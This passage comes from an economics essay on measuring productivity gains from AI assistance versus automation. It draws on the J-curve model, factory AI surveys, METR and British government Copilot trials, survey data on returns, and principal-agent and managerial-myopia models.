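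Roach doubted that computers were responsible for the stronger productivity growth of the 1990s. In *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he asked whether the growth had more to do with "tenacious corporate cost-cutting". If he was right, the gains that finally appeared in the statistics were largely hard savings.

### The productivity J-curve

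*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turned the idea of complementary investment into a model. It covers general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through most of the economy and keep improving. When firms adopt one, they use staff and equipment to build assets that nobody records, such as new procedures and trained employees. Measured productivity is then too low, because recorded output has fallen while recorded inputs have not. Later, these assets help produce goods that firms do record, and measured productivity is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

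Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. In year 1 it takes ten of them off their usual work to redesign its procedures around a new computer system, and sales fall to $9 million. In year 2 the ten return to their usual work, and the new procedures, which last one year, add $1.1 million to sales. That is a 10% return on the $1 million in lost sales.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
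|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales | $10m | $9m | $11.1m |
| Unrecorded asset built | $0 | $1m | $0 |
| Contribution of unrecorded asset | $0 | $0 | $1.1m |
| Recorded sales per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $111,000 |
| Growth in measured productivity | – | −10% | +23% |
| Growth in true productivity | – | 0% | 0% |

Adding the value of the asset the firm built in year 1 to that year's sales, and subtracting the asset's contribution from sales in year 2, gives true productivity of $10 million every year. The firm made a sound investment at an ordinary rate of return, but its figures show a slump followed by a boom.

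The general equation for the error is:

measured growth − true growth = (rK/Y) × g(K) − (zI/Y) × g(I)

K is the stock of unrecorded assets, and r is the value of using one unit of it for a year. I is the amount of new unrecorded investment, and z is its price. Y is recorded output, and g( ) is a growth rate. A share of output multiplied by a growth rate equals the change in dollars divided by output, so the dollar amounts in the example can go directly into the equation. In year 1, unrecorded investment rises by $1 million. The error is −$1 million divided by the previous year's sales of $10 million, or −10%. In year 2, the contribution of unrecorded assets rises by $1.1 million and unrecorded investment falls by $1 million. The error is $2.1 million divided by the previous year's sales of $9 million, or +23%.

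If the two terms grow at the same rate, they cancel out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this for research and development, where spending had been steady for decades and the correction made almost no difference. Software spending was still growing quickly, so the correction for software was large.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate assets that nobody records. An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer equipment in a firm was associated with about $12 of stock-market value. The extra $11 could represent the procedures and skills that the firm had built around the equipment. After correcting for such assets, Brynjolfsson's team put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004. *The Productivity J-Curve*, the version they published in 2021, put the difference at 15.9% by the end of 2017.

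These estimates rely on investors valuing firms correctly, but a high share price can also reflect market power or too much optimism. The $12 figure also has a standard error of about $4. Bresnahan used a similar shortcut in 1986, inferring the value of mainframe computers to financial firms from how much the firms were willing to pay. He concluded that the machines were worth at least one and a half to two times what they cost. Attewell objected that this method assumes the computers firms bought did them some good. Share prices are better evidence than purchases because investors can mark down a firm that wastes its money, but share prices also reflect expectations.

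The correction also does not explain the fall in productivity growth after 2004. Unrecorded investment was already large before that year, and in the 2018 draft the corrected figures show a slightly worse slowdown than the uncorrected ones.

The J-curve is a serious problem for a manager who has to show a return within a year, because the firm in the example would have looked better at the end of year 1 if it had never started. But the model doesn't distinguish between technology that replaces workers and technology that assists them. Automating a claims department also takes unrecorded investment, such as redesigning procedures and cleaning up data. The J-curve supports the case for a bias toward automation only if assistance needs more of this investment or takes longer to produce a return. That is plausible, since a firm that automates a job can stop paying the salary on a known date,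 but none of this research measured it.

### Early tests on AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI was already distorting the figures. American output grew about half a percentage point less per year in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. To account for that shortfall in 2017, firms would have had to make about $107 billion of unrecorded AI-related investment. Their visible investment in AI in 2016 was $26 billion to $39 billion, so the unrecorded investment would have had to be about three or four times as large. That ratio is lower than the one for computers, but AI spending had been far smaller a few years earlier, too small to explain the shortfall for most of the period. In the revised version of their paper, they described the effects of AI as small but growing.

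The most detailed test so far comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about technologies such as machine vision and AI that predicts equipment failures. The data cover about 28,500 plants in 2021 and about 55,000 firms between 2012 and 2017. The surveys came before ChatGPT and similar systems.

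Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. In 2021, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after adjusting for size, age, management and other technology. Among firms tracked from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2%.

A third method, which used plant managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise had held them back, gave a much larger loss, about 44%. It assumes that such expertise affects whether a plant adopts AI but otherwise has little to do with how well the plant runs. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on having the expertise. These were about 3% of the sample, and many had poorly digitised records, so the estimate is a poor guide to the loss at a typical factory.

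McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so there is little sign that plants turned to AI because they were struggling. About 23% of plants used any AI in 2021.

Recovery came later, at least for firms that survived. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use in 2017 was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment over the next four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in output per worker. McElheran and colleagues warn that these figures probably overstate AI's benefits, since firms that expected to grow may have been quicker to adopt it.

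The pattern is a J-curve, as in the model. In the model, productivity only appears to dip, because the firm is building something valuable that nobody records, but McElheran and colleagues argue that much of the loss in factories was real. Half-finished goods piled up between stages of production, and plants bought more robots. Plants over 25 years old did worst, and many of them gave up management practices that had served them well. Fewer of their shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in productivity at older plants.

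Plants also cut staff in the short run, according to the third method. As in Sassone's offices, a firm could spend less on wages and still be worse off. But the surveys did not ask why managers cut jobs, so they cannot show whether managers did so partly to record a saving.

### Improvements that people only imagined

Some expected gains from office computers were missing from the figures because they never occurred. Attewell describes an experiment in which people wrote documents either by hand or on a word processor. Those with word processors made nearly five times as many changes. Independent experts judged that fewer than half of the changes meant to refine the text made it easier to understand, and the word-processed documents were no better than the handwritten ones.

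Brian Pentland studied more than a thousand auditors at the US Internal Revenue Service who worked on laptops. Auditors who used the software more believed their work had improved in quality. Many thought a word-processed report would make a taxpayer more willing to accept an unfavourable result. When Pentland checked the case files, he found that the software had improved neither the speed nor the quality of their work, and that some programs were associated with slower work. The word-processed reports made no difference to the outcome.

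In another set of experiments, managers and business students planned a factory's production, some with a spreadsheet that let them test different plans before choosing one. Those with the spreadsheet made no better decisions than those without it, but they were convinced their decisions were better. Many still believed this after the researchers told them about the method's limits.

A finance department would have been right not to count these gains. The studies also show why user satisfaction surveys are a poor way to tell whether work has improved, and why trials of AI assistants need to measure the work itself. The people who reported the benefits did so honestly. They could see that their documents looked better, but had no easy way to learn that their readers did not care.

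The benefits of computers are harder to judge when they let people do more work and nobody knows what the extra work was worth. Attewell collected figures from firms in the New York area on 489 uses of computers, such as processing invoices or assessing loans. Managers reported that output per worker had risen by 78% on average, but the volume of work had risen by 76%. Dividing 1.76 by 1.78 gives 0.99, so the firms needed only about 1% fewer people for these tasks.

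Some of the extra work was useful. Employers who bought group health insurance, for example, began asking for detailed breakdowns of how the insurer spent their money, and insurers that could not supply them lost clients. Other work was probably wasted, such as extra drafts of a memo or copies sent to colleagues who did not need them. Because the saving went into extra work rather than lower spending, nearly all of it was soft.

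### Why the money went to unproven systems

If firms had strongly preferred gains they could record, we would expect them to have used office computers mainly to cut staff. Some did. Attewell obtained figures from a large insurer that had introduced email and office automation to control overheads. It cut many clerical jobs but also created many managerial ones, much like the firms in Sassone's office studies.

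Across the firms in Attewell's sample, 19% of the computer systems led to fewer people doing the task, 20% led to more, and 61% made no difference. Overall employment rose by 1.3% as a result. The number of managers in the United States nearly doubled between 1972 and 1988, from 7.3 million to 14.2 million, although Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin had predicted that automation would leave the economy with 11 million fewer jobs by 1990.

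How firms approved the spending is less clear. According to Brynjolfsson, many firms still justified computers mainly by lower administrative costs. He also cites a review of large companies that found surprisingly little formal analysis behind their IT investments. Attewell, however, visited several firms where almost any request for new equipment had to include spreadsheet models of its costs and returns, often with pie charts. Managers spent many hours on these models, frequently at home, whereas an earlier generation might have written a short memo. Because computers had made figures easier to produce, senior managers could more easily demand them.

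The valve makers spent 78% of their IT budgets on systems that Weill could not link to better performance. This is evidence against a strong version of the premise that approvers favour gains they can record. A weaker version could still be true, because a manager may have needed to promise clerical savings to get a system approved and then used it for something else. The bias would then have affected the business case but not how the system was used.

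## How far the gains from AI assistance can be measured

Researchers in the 1980s had to infer the effects of computers by comparing firms that had spent different amounts on them. A firm that buys an AI assistant today can give it to some employees and not to others, and compare their work. If this is easy to do, the premise that gains from assisting workers are hard to record is wrong, or at best true only of firms that don't make the comparison.

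Several companies and research groups have compared work done with and without AI assistance. They can usually tell whether people worked faster, and sometimes whether they worked better. They have had more trouble determining how much either improvement was worth to the employer.

### Trials in customer service and programming

Customer service is a good place to measure the gains from AI assistance, because the software logs how long each contact took and how it ended. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used such records to study 5,172 support agents at one company. Because the company introduced its AI assistant in stages, they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the best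 agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

A finance department could put a monetary value on that result. If the number of customer problems stays the same, agents who work 15% faster need about 13% fewer hours to solve them (1 − 1/1.15). But as in the earlier example of a hundred office staff, the company lowers its payroll only if it cuts jobs or hours.

The assistant in that study used an early GPT model, so the 15% figure is dated. In a more recent experiment with a drafting assistant at Alibaba, Ni and colleagues concluded that the assistant improved agents' conversations with customers but did no more to resolve the customers' problems. A company that tracked only the length of chats would have missed this difference.

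Programmers' work varies more from task to task, which makes it harder to compare. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the trial. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers in effect tossed a coin for every task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. They measured the effect as:

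change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have thought they finished in 1 hour 36 minutes when they had taken about 2 hours 23 minutes. An employer who asked these developers how much time they saved would have recorded a saving even though the work took longer.

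The trial had only 16 developers, who knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average. The tools dated from February to June 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to its effect now. The developers' misjudgement is the more lasting finding, although the small sample limits it too.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger because the developers who expected the most from AI were underrepresented in the data. Some refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and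 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

The time spent on each task had become harder to record because developers often set an AI agent to work on one task and did something else while they waited. If two tasks run side by side for an hour, it is unclear how many minutes belong to each.

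METR (2026) also looked for a cheaper method. It had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with the programming agent Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer alone. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times faster with the agent. METR's researcher treated this as a soft upper limit and believed the true gain was substantially lower. An engineer may ask an agent for a tool that would have taken a week to write by hand because it now takes ten minutes. Without AI, the engineer would not have built the tool, so the agent did not save a week of work.

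### Minutes saved in British government

In late 2024, the British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, on ordinary office work. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that the 20,000 civil servants who had it saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

The average comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered. Each chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. They did not time anyone's work or survey staff without Copilot.

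The Department for Work and Pensions went further in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) by comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is better evidence than the 26-minute figure, but it is still weak. Staff had volunteered for Copilot or been nominated by colleagues, nobody had recorded how they worked beforehand, and the analysis relied on people's own estimates. Users also rated the quality of their work higher than non-users did, but the tax auditors with laptops had done the same even though their case files showed no improvement.

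For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a diary for a week, noting each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then corrected the savings by counting as a loss all the time spent on output that staff threw away or on tasks they did only because Copilot was available. Suppose an employee spends half an hour generating a picture that would have taken two hours to draw. The diary shows a saving of an hour and a half, but if the employee would never have drawn the picture, the evaluators count a loss of half an hour.

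| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | Average hours saved, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction is severe, since some of the additional work may have been worth doing. It still helps show whether the department could have done its old work in less time, and for most of these tasks the result is much less encouraging than the diary results.

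The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took under 13 minutes on average, compared with almost 42 for the others. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others' scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a time saving for data analysis. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of the gap between the groups.

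The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. But productivity was not a key aim of the study, and the evaluators collected little data on it, so these findings do not prove that the tool failed. They show that an organisation can run a careful pilot and measure the time saved, yet still not know whether to renew the licences. The department concluded that value for money needed further evaluation.

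### Where a saved hour goes

*Forget Layoffs*, by the research and advisory firm Gartner, reports that teams using AI save five hours per person per week, but that most of this time tends to go on tasks that add no value. Five hours is 12.5% of a 40-hour week. Gartner's *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing* says that AI cuts headcount by 0% to 3% when it merely helps people do the same work with the same procedures. Gartner does not explain how it arrived at these numbers, and they may describe different firms. If they are roughly right, less than a quarter of the time saved turns into lower payroll.

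Time savings from AI are hard to turn into freed posts, partly because each person saves only a little. Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a civil servant's day, so it takes roughly 23 people to free up one full-time post. Unless those 23 do interchangeable work, their manager cannot redistribute it so that one post is no longer needed.

Workers spend some of the time AI saves them on rest. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned using theirs for training sessions or a lunchtime walk. This may help the employer if people return more alert or stay in the job longer, but accountants are unlikely to be able to trace the benefit.

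Some of the time AI saves goes into work that matters less. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median estimate for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive data dashboard, which would have taken far longer by hand but which the project did not much need.

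Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed the largest increases, at least tenfold on two measures. It could inspect published work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

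Checking AI output takes up some of the time it saves. Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* reports a survey by the software company Foxit in which executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but said they spent about 4 hours 20 minutes verifying its output, leaving a net saving of about 16 minutes. Foxit sells document software and the figures are people's guesses, so the net saving should not be taken literally. In the British diaries, staff said that checking took less time than usual for 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, but more time for 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews, which suggests that the burden depends on the task.

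Time saved at one step can also fail to raise a firm's output when a later step is already at capacity. Suppose ten bank analysts write four credit reports each a week, and one manager can approve 40. With an AI assistant, the analysts write six each. The manager now receives 60 reports but still approves 40, so the bank lends no more than before. Each analyst is 50% more productive, but the extra reports go unapproved until the bank appoints a second approver or changes its rules.

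Something similar seems to be happening in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing their code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster. Faros observed teams rather than assigning AI at random, so AI may not have caused all of this. Even so, firms that measure only individual output may overstate the gain from AI.

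In November 2026, Gartner advised finance chiefs to decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up. Its analyst Grace Gstalder described AI-generated capacity as "a resource, not a return." *Three steps for CFOs to turn AI time savings into business* (Gibson, 2026) advises CFOs to choose priorities with the board, write the use of saved time into teams' objectives, and follow it through to results such as revenue or more accurate forecasts.

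One suggested use of the freed hours is to bring work back from outside suppliers, which can produce a measurable saving. If a legal team uses its spare hours to review leases that a law firm used to review for $150,000 a year, the employer no longer pays that bill. It gets a hard saving from augmentation without dismissing any of its own staff, although the law firm may need fewer people. The gains from assistance are therefore not always soft, but someone has to find a bill that the freed hours can replace, and many teams do not have one.

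Including time savings in performance targets is riskier, because it gives staff a reason to report hours they have not saved. Gartner (2026) found in May that even finance departments were adopting AI faster than they were getting the value their chiefs expected from it.

### Why surveys of returns disagree

Survey results differ widely on whether firms are profiting from AI. Wharton Human-AI Research's *GenAI in the Enterprise* summarises a 2025 survey of senior leaders, in which over 70% said their organisations measured the return on generative AI, and three in four of those reported a positive return. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 professionals and business leaders, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it was having a meaningful effect on earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit. Estrada (2026), in *The companies getting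 the most from AI*, notes that the 37% had not changed in a year. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of nearly 6,000 executives, about nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

Differences in the questions explain some of the apparent conflict between these results. A company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in EBIT might spend $1 million on AI assistants and estimate that they bring in $2 million. The ROI would be 100%, so its finance chief could report a positive return to Wharton. The $1 million net gain would be 1% of EBIT, which the finance chief could reasonably tell McKinsey was not meaningful. The gain would also be 0.1% of revenue, too small to notice in a measure of the whole firm's productivity.

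The $2 million might itself be a soft saving, calculated from hours and salaries. A firm can count such a saving in its ROI even if it doesn't affect EBIT.

The two surveys' results also cover different groups of organisations. Wharton's figure of three in four counts only organisations that measured a return. If 70% measured it, about 53% of the whole sample reported a positive return. Firms may also be more likely to measure projects they expect to succeed. The NBER survey included firms that did not use AI, and its three-year period began when few companies had done more than experiment with it.

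Whether a gain counts as a success also depends on what the firm expected. Moore (2026) reports in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that, according to Gartner, just 3% of organisations said they had hit their goals for productivity and savings from AI. A firm that aimed for a 30% gain and got 10% would count as a failure by Gartner's measure but as a success in Wharton's survey.

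In McKinsey's survey, more than twice as many respondents noticed a gain in their own work as saw one in their company's profit. This is the most telling comparison for the premise about recording gains, because the same people answered both questions. Either much of the personal gain was imaginary, as with the METR developers, or it was real but did not show up in the company's accounts. A survey cannot determine which explanation is right.

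### Counting tokens and lines of code

Some firms measure AI use from data their software already records. AI models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and vendors often charge by the token, so a company can see how many each employee uses. It can also count active users or work out how much of its code AI wrote.

AI's share of a program's code measures how much AI is used, and it can rise without the program doing anything new. Suppose people wrote 900 lines of a program and AI wrote 100, so AI's share is 10%. If the team then asks AI to rewrite its part and gets 900 long-winded lines that do the same job, AI's share rises to 50%. Becker and colleagues avoided counting lines of code for this reason, and defined the tasks before anyone knew whether AI would be available for them.

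Employees can also raise the numbers on purpose. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of token use after staff gamed it, according to a post on the blog VibecodedThis, *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. The blog is a weak source, and the post wrongly states that METR's second trial never took place. But the behaviour it describes is what one would expect, since an employee ranked by tokens can have an agent summarise the same documents all night. The firm then pays for those tokens and counts them as progress.

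The British diaries are a better-documented case of a proxy that was misleading even though nobody cheated. Image generation looked as useful as drafting documents when measured by reported hours. Once the evaluators subtracted pictures that were never used or that nobody had needed, they found that image generation took the department more time than it saved.

Finance chiefs at technology companies have begun to argue against measuring AI's value by counting use or output. Sarah Friar of OpenAI wants companies to judge AI by the work it completes instead of by seats and active users (Estrada, 2026, *4 questions that reveal if your AI spend is paying off*). OpenAI sells AI, so Friar has an interest in a measure that makes it look good, and completed work can also be a mere proxy for business value. Zane Rowe, the finance chief of the business-software company Workday, said that AI might let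 a finance team produce twice as many reports, but that this alone would not make the business better (Estrada, 2026, *More output isn’t better business*). Rowe preferred to ask whether the team anticipated problems and improved decisions, which is closer to what a firm wants but much harder to count.

### What a firm's own trial would take

A firm that wants to know whether an AI assistant is worth its cost can introduce it to teams in random order. Suppose an insurer has 40 claims teams. It gives the assistant to ten teams each quarter, chosen by lot, and compares the teams that have it with those still waiting. Drawing lots prevents the keenest teams from going first, which was the main weakness of the Department for Work and Pensions' comparison. Every team eventually gets the assistant, so fewer people should object.

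The insurer has to choose which outcomes to measure before it starts. For software, Shore, in *Are You Getting Your Money’s Worth from AI?*, divides these into delivery speed, unintended consequences and business outcomes. For claims, they might be the cost per settled claim, the share that customers reopen, and the number of customers who renew. A few experienced assessors could also check a sample of files for errors without knowing which teams had used AI.

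Assigning AI access to whole teams is usually better than assigning it to individual people or tasks, because colleagues share what they learn from the assistant and a delay in approvals shows up only in the team's finished work. METR considered a similar change, giving each developer AI for every task or for none. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make refusals to take part more of a problem and small effects harder to detect. An employer has more control over who takes part than METR had, but it cannot easily stop staff in the waiting group from using AI on their own phones.

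The main obstacle is numbers. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

A trial needs 16 × (s/d)² people in each group to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in output at the usual 5% level of significance. Here s is the standard deviation of output between employees and d is the difference the firm wants to detect, both as a percentage of average output. If the standard deviation is 20% and the firm hopes to detect a gain of 5%, it needs 16 × (20/5)², or 256 people in each group. To detect a gain of 2%, it needs 1,600. If the firm assigns whole teams to each group, it needs even more people, because members of the same team tend to resemble each other.

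The office of a hundred in the earlier example, whose assistant saved 5% of everyone's time, is too small to run this trial. Good records from before the rollout would help, since the firm could then compare each person's output with their own past output. If the two correlate at 0.8, the requirement falls to about 92 people per group, but that is still 184 in total. Large call centres have enough staff for that, but most legal departments don't, and their output is also hard to count.

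Waiting also costs money if the assistant works. In the earlier example, it saved each person $5,000 of time a year and the licence cost $2,000, a net gain of $3,000. Withholding it from 256 people for six months would therefore cost the firm $384,000. If the assistant were useless, the same delay would save $256,000 in licences. Either way, the firm also needs someone to design the trial and analyse the data. METR's first trial involved only 16 developers, but at $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, their pay alone would have come to about $74,000, and the estimate still ranged from 2% to 39%.

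METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because tasks assigned to the group without AI will take increasingly more extra effort. The results also go out of date quickly. An insurer that spends a year on its rollout will learn about a product that the vendor has probably replaced. If the gains follow a J-curve, the last teams will receive the assistant before the first have finished adapting to it.

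An insurer that dismissed 20 claims handlers would need the same kind of trial to work out its net saving, but not to report the wages it no longer paid.

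## Why managers, investors and vendors prefer gains they can report

Saved wages may be easier to record than better work, but this affects which AI applications firms deploy only if the people who propose, approve or sell them have a reason to care about what appears in the accounts. Otherwise, a manager who knows about the difference could still choose whichever project is worth more. Economists were studying such reasons long before firms could buy AI.

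### A manager with two duties and one target

In economics, a principal is someone who hires another person, the agent, to act for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how a principal should pay an agent who has several tasks when only some of the results can be measured. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

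In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task. The principal benefits from the effort but cannot see it, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The agent adds effort to a task until the extra bonus no longer makes up for the extra work.

Suppose the principal can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all, and the agent does some of both. The best bonus for each extra unit of effort on task 1 is then:

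bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal, and d is the effort the agent withdraws from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. Suppose an extra hour on either task is worth $10. If the tasks do not compete for the agent's attention, d is 0 and the best bonus is the full $10. If each extra hour on task 1 takes half an hour from task 2, the best bonus is $5, and if it takes a whole hour, there should be no bonus. The bonus should be smaller still when the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

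When two tasks compete for a worker's effort, a principal who cannot measure one can encourage it only by paying less for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home improvement contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the date but cannot easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the job is worthless without some of these, any bonus for speed does harm, because the builder puts all their effort into finishing early. A builder on a fixed fee is willing to do a certain amount of work anyway and has no reason to favour one part of it, so they will follow the homeowner's wishes.

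An operations manager can use AI to cut posts or to help staff do better work. Both take money, engineers and the manager's own time, so the more the firm rewards the manager for lowering the department's recorded costs, the more the manager will neglect using AI to help staff.

But a firm that understands this should weaken the reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that many firms do. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent representatives where they found it hard to measure each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Where firms weaken incentives like this, managers have less personal reason to prefer recorded savings.

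Another of the model's results suggests a remedy. A principal with two agents should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. A firm could ask one executive to look for savings from AI and give another a separate budget for AI assistants, with no savings target.

### How far a reporting bias can shift a budget

As an illustration, suppose a manager divides an AI budget of 1 between replacement (r) and augmentation (a). The true value of the split is √r + √a. The square roots mean that each extra dollar spent on either use brings in less than the one before, so the best split is half and half. The accounts record the whole gain from replacement but only a share θ of the gain from augmentation:

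reported value = √r + θ√a

The manager maximises this figure by shifting money until the last dollar adds the same reported value in either use. That happens when 1/(2√r) = θ/(2√a), which simplifies to a = θ²r.

| Share of augmentation's gain reported (θ) | Spent on replacement | Spent on augmentation | True value | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.414 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 64% | 36% | 1.400 | 1% |
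| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 6% | 1.213 | 14% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 29% |

If the accounts record only half the gain from augmentation, the manager spends 80% of the budget on replacement. Compared with an even split, this lowers the true value by about 5% but raises the reported value by about 5%, so the manager appears to have improved the firm's results.

The loss is small because, at an even split, the last dollar earns the same in both uses, so moving a little money from one to the other costs almost nothing. If AI's gains are worth 2% of a firm's revenue, losing 5% of them costs the firm about 0.1% of revenue. A rival with perfect accounts would have only that advantage, which is too small to drive anyone out of business, so competition may fail to correct the bias. The staff, however, could be much worse off if the firm spends 80% rather than 50% of the budget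 on replacing them.

A firm would therefore also gain little by fixing its accounts, and researchers might be unable to detect such a small improvement.

Executives can also use their judgement. A manager who counts reported gains in full and unreported gains at half weight behaves as if θ were 0.75 when it is really 0.5. The split is then 64 to 36, and the firm loses only 1% of the value.

These figures assume that the value of each use grows with the square root of spending. If returns diminish more slowly, with value equal to spending raised to the power of 0.8, a firm with a θ of 0.5 puts 97% of its budget into replacement and loses about 10% of the potential value. The illustration also assumes that both uses are equally valuable. In a real firm, θ would vary between departments, and would probably be higher in a call centre that logs every contact than in a legal team.

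### Short-sighted managers and clear-sighted investors

A firm can reduce its managers' bonuses, but its senior managers still have to worry about the share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers might therefore inflate earnings at the company's long-term expense, even when investors see through it. Many economists in the 1980s had doubted that worrying about the share price would make managers short-sighted, because investors would not be fooled.

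In Stein's model, investors use this year's earnings to predict later ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up an investment that would have paid off later, and investors cannot see this happen. But they know managers are tempted to do it, so they assume every company's earnings are somewhat inflated and discount them. If a manager invested properly, investors would still discount the company's earnings and undervalue its shares. So every manager inflates earnings, and companies lose good investments even though investors correctly allow for the inflation.

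The lowest return that a manager will accept on an investment investors cannot see, h, is given by:

1 + h = (1 + k)/(1 − s) × (1 + s × q/k)

Suppose shareholders require a return of 10% and investors expect half of any change in earnings to last. A manager who doesn't expect to sell any of their own shares at this year's price accepts any investment that returns at least 10%, as shareholders would want. But if the manager expects to sell just 2% of their shares at that price, they require a return of at least 23% and reject an investment that would return 20%.

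Stein gives the example of a company that temporarily spends more on looking after its clients so that they will stay longer. Outsiders cannot see this investment because the accounts show only higher operating costs. Investors can easily identify spending on a factory, so managers are least likely to cut that. Teaching staff to work well with an AI assistant is like the spending on clients. As with the J-curve, though, Stein's model gives managers a reason to favour replacement only if assistance needs more unseen investment than automation does.

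The pressure also varies between firms. Investors learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings, so its managers have less reason to inflate them. Managers of mature companies may feel more pressure, because those companies' earnings are a better guide to their future.

The economist Michael Jensen thought investor pressure did more good than harm because it stopped managers from spending shareholders' money on projects that mainly pleased themselves. On that view, a finance chief who demands recorded savings from AI protects shareholders from the kind of enthusiasm that led tax auditors to overrate their laptops.

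### What finance chiefs said they would give up

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 about how far they would go to report the earnings that investors expected, and interviewed 20 others at length. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), an expanded version with more interviews, reports that 80% would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. It also reports that 55% would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value, and 78% would give up value to make earnings smoother from year to year.

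One question comes close to directly testing whether approvers prefer gains they can report. The executives considered a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. The project would lower the current quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. They put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the lower earnings would make it miss them. The project was equally good in both cases, so the 21-point difference came from how the quarter's results would look.

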